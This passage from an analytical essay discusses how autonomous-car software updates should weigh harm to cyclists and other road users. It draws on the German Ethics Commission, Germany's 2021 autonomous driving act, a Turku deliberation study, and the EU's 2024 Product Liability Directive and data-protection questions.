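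The Commission suggests that a general rule of programming cars to minimise the number of victims could respect individuals, and might be justified, if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Before anyone knows who will be hit, such a rule is in everyone's interest, including the eventual victims'. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

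This gives a useful test for updates. In the invented figures for overtaking, a switch from wide to close passes lowers total injuries from 4 to 3.5 per million but raises injuries to cyclists from 1 to 3. Cyclists could not regard that as in their interest. Taken literally, though, "equal measure" would also rule out an update that halved the risk to cyclists and cut the risk to passengers by a tenth. A more sensible test would require only that no group's risk rises.

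The Commission did not follow its argument all the way through. It refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but said that when several lives are already in immediate danger, it may be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. It admitted that its members had not reached a consensus.

### Germany's 2021 law on accident avoidance

The German legislature adopted several of the Commission's rules in its 2021 act on autonomous driving. Section 1e, as Kirchmair translates it, requires every such vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

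- Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid harm to human life, it does not weigh people further by personal characteristics.

A 2022 decree added what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". If the car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not give those people's protection less weight. A manufacturer may therefore treat both groups equally or favour the people outside the car.

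The act leaves other dilemmas open. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that it does not define personal characteristics. If a car must hit either a jaywalker or someone crossing legally, it is unclear whether obeying the law counts as such a characteristic. The act also does not settle whether the number of victims matters. It contains neither the Commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another nor a duty to save the larger group.

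Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the act follows the German Constitutional Court in rejecting such offsetting, but they want a clear statement. Kirchmair would consider allowing it. Kirchmair thinks that states' duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights gives harm reduction a prominent role and may even permit a car to kill one person to save five. Surveys such as the Moral Machine also support this view, but Kirchmair warns against settling the matter by survey alone.

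The legislature's silence is defensible because its own experts disagreed and these cases are not yet urgent, since the act so far concerns a limited number of vehicles in designated areas. But until the legislature decides, the manufacturer has to, and according to both papers it is the wrong party to do so.

The gap also affects ordinary driving. The ban on personal characteristics applies only when the car must endanger one life or another, and riding a bicycle is probably not a personal characteristic. These provisions don't specify how much weight the software must give a cyclist's safety when the car overtakes, so a developer could halve that weight and still comply with them.

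### What five people in Turku agreed on

In a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, Saarinen looked for settings that the public would accept. Five people aged 23 to 56 worked through five crash scenarios in individual interviews of 31 to 43 minutes and had to defend each answer. The same five then met online for 72 minutes and tried to agree, under rules that required them to be sincere, clear and open-minded.

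| Whom the car could hit or sacrifice | Answer the group adopted | In favour before the discussion | In favour after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people ahead or one bystander | Do not swerve into the bystander | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Three passengers or one pedestrian | Protect the pedestrian | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| One passenger or one pedestrian | Protect the pedestrian | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| One passenger or three jaywalkers | Protect the passenger | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
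| A child ahead or an elderly person | Do not choose by age | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Saarinen draws two principles from these answers. The car should confine harm to whoever is responsible for the danger. By default, this is its user, who chose the car and benefits from it. The car should also be predictable, so that people know how it decides and can stay safe by obeying the law. The thesis therefore recommends written rules over software that optimises outcomes. Three participants considered it immoral to let owners adjust the car's ethics, one would allow minor options, and one was in favour. Another worry was that manufacturers would cut corners inside a "black box".

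Five people, chosen partly for their ability to argue, cannot represent the public, and Saarinen acknowledges that they had similar cultural and educational backgrounds. The outcomes in the scenarios were also certain, unlike those of a real overtaking manoeuvre. A learned system might be predictable enough if its behaviour had been measured and published, but nobody compared such a system with a written one. The group's rule on responsibility is severe, since it lets three people die for crossing the road illegally.

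The changes of mind are more instructive than the rules. Three of the five at first wanted to spare the child rather than the elderly person, but two of them dropped that position when they had to defend it against the others. They may have heard better arguments or yielded to social pressure. Either way, a public body that sets these weights should expect a discussion to produce different answers from a questionnaire.

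Participants also thought that passengers could bear responsibility only if they had been able to learn how the car makes decisions. An update can undermine that condition, because someone who accepted the rules when buying a car has not accepted different ones installed overnight. A developer who relies on the passenger's consent therefore has to announce such changes beforehand.

### Different treatment before and after an update

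Suppose two cyclists ride along the same street a week apart. The same car leaves 1.6 metres when passing the first and 1.9 metres when passing the second, because its software was updated in between. Nothing about the cyclists justifies the difference, but it is the result of ordinary improvement. Withholding the update would have left the second cyclist worse off without helping the first.

If the gap shrinks from 1.9 metres to 1.6, the second cyclist is entitled to a reason. New facts about oncoming traffic could justify the change, but it would be unfair if it came from giving cyclists' safety less weight without a public decision to do so.

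Differences between cars on the road at the same time are harder to justify, because the better software already exists. A staged release creates such differences for a few weeks, which is fair because it helps catch faults early. Staged releases would become unfair if the developer always tried new software in the same neighbourhood.

Old hardware can make the difference last for years. Popa (2026) reports in *Nobody knows how long a software-defined car lasts* that Teslas with older computers need new computers and cameras for unsupervised driving. The carmaker Rivian tries to build in enough spare capacity for seven to ten years of upgrades, while the average car in the US is 12.8 years old. EU rules require five years of updates for phones but set no minimum for cars.

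Rivian promises safety and security updates for as long as a customer owns the car, but it doesn't promise new features. An update that makes cars leave more room when overtaking cyclists could count as either. If the company treats it as a feature, older cars will give cyclists less room for many years, and cyclists can't choose which car overtakes them. The Commission suggested a check that makes the automated function unavailable when a critical update is missing. Older cars could then still lack some improvements, but none could drive itself below a common minimum standard.

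### Liability for updates, missing updates and learning

When an update contributes to an injury, the victim needs someone to claim compensation from. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

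Member states must put the directive into national law. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

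A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from a software update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates.

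Software is not defective merely because a better version exists. If a new release widens the gap left when passing cyclists from 1.6 metres to 1.9, a cyclist injured under the old release still has to show that the old software was unsafe. This protects developers who improve their products, because an improvement doesn't count as an admission that the earlier version was defective.

Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The same law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), explains in its preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. A developer therefore can't avoid liability for a dangerous pass by blaming what the software learned in operation. If an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a product,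 the law treats it as newly placed on the market at that moment. A car sold in 2025 could thus come under the new rules after a major update in 2027.

Manufacturers still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. While a product remains under their control, knowledge gained after the sale also counts. Fleet data may make this defence harder to use, because a developer with thousands of recordings of close passes will struggle to argue that nobody could have found the problem.

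An injured cyclist must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the cyclist need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as one source of such complexity. An opaque network may therefore weaken its developer's position in court, although the developer can rebut the presumption.

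Liability does not make the underlying decision legitimate, or even public. Courts can protect trade secrets, so a judge might examine the weight the software gives to a cyclist's injury in a restricted hearing, while other cyclists never learn what it is. People can also claim compensation under the directive only for specified kinds of damage, such as death, injury and damage to property. Neither discrimination nor exposure to a higher risk is enough on its own to trigger liability.

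Suppose an update prevents 20 injuries to passengers and causes 20 similar ones to cyclists. If courts compensate both groups alike, the developer's costs stay the same. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent injuries, but little reason to distribute the remaining risk fairly.

If a legislature prescribed the weights, it would also change who answers for them. The EU's product liability directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if its product is defective because it complied with legal requirements. A person injured as a result might then have no claim under the directive, though member states may set up compensation schemes. Since the public would gain control over the weights, it would be fair for it to help pay for the consequences.

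### People recorded by the fleet

Much of the evidence for improving or auditing these cars consists of recordings of people who never agreed to take part. Tesla asks owners for permission to collect fleet-learning clips, but cyclists who appear in them have no such choice. In rule 15, the Commission lets vehicle keepers and users decide whether to pass on their data, and requires serious alternatives so that their consent is voluntary. It also wants factory settings to prevent data collection not needed for safety. For passers-by, it notes only that any consent needed from them "also requires legally compliant approaches".

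It is impossible to ask every cyclist for consent, so processing their data needs another justification. The Commission considered a statute that would give democratic legitimacy to processing the data needed for vehicle control. The 2021 German act does some of this. According to Kriebitz and colleagues, the Federal Motor Transport Authority can request data such as locations, times of use and speeds, and research institutions can receive anonymous data. The EU's general data protection law still applies. The new liability rules add little, because a privacy infringement alone is not grounds for a claim under them.

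Specifying the behaviour in advance would reduce the need for recordings but not remove it, since developers still have to train the software to detect cyclists and check how the rules work in traffic. They can limit the intrusion by storing the distance and speed of each pass and deleting faces. But this makes it harder to check whether a car detects children as reliably as adults, which requires some information about age. One of the Turku participants feared that a car able to rank people by age would depend on a surveillance database. A camera can estimate age without one, but a large archive of street recordings could become such a database if nobody limits its use.

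Deleting recordings can also hurt the people it protects. A cyclist injured in a close pass may need the recording to prove a claim, and has three years under the directive to start proceedings after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Developers could delete recordings of uneventful passes as soon as they have taken measurements from them, and keep recordings of injuries until the time for a claim runs out.
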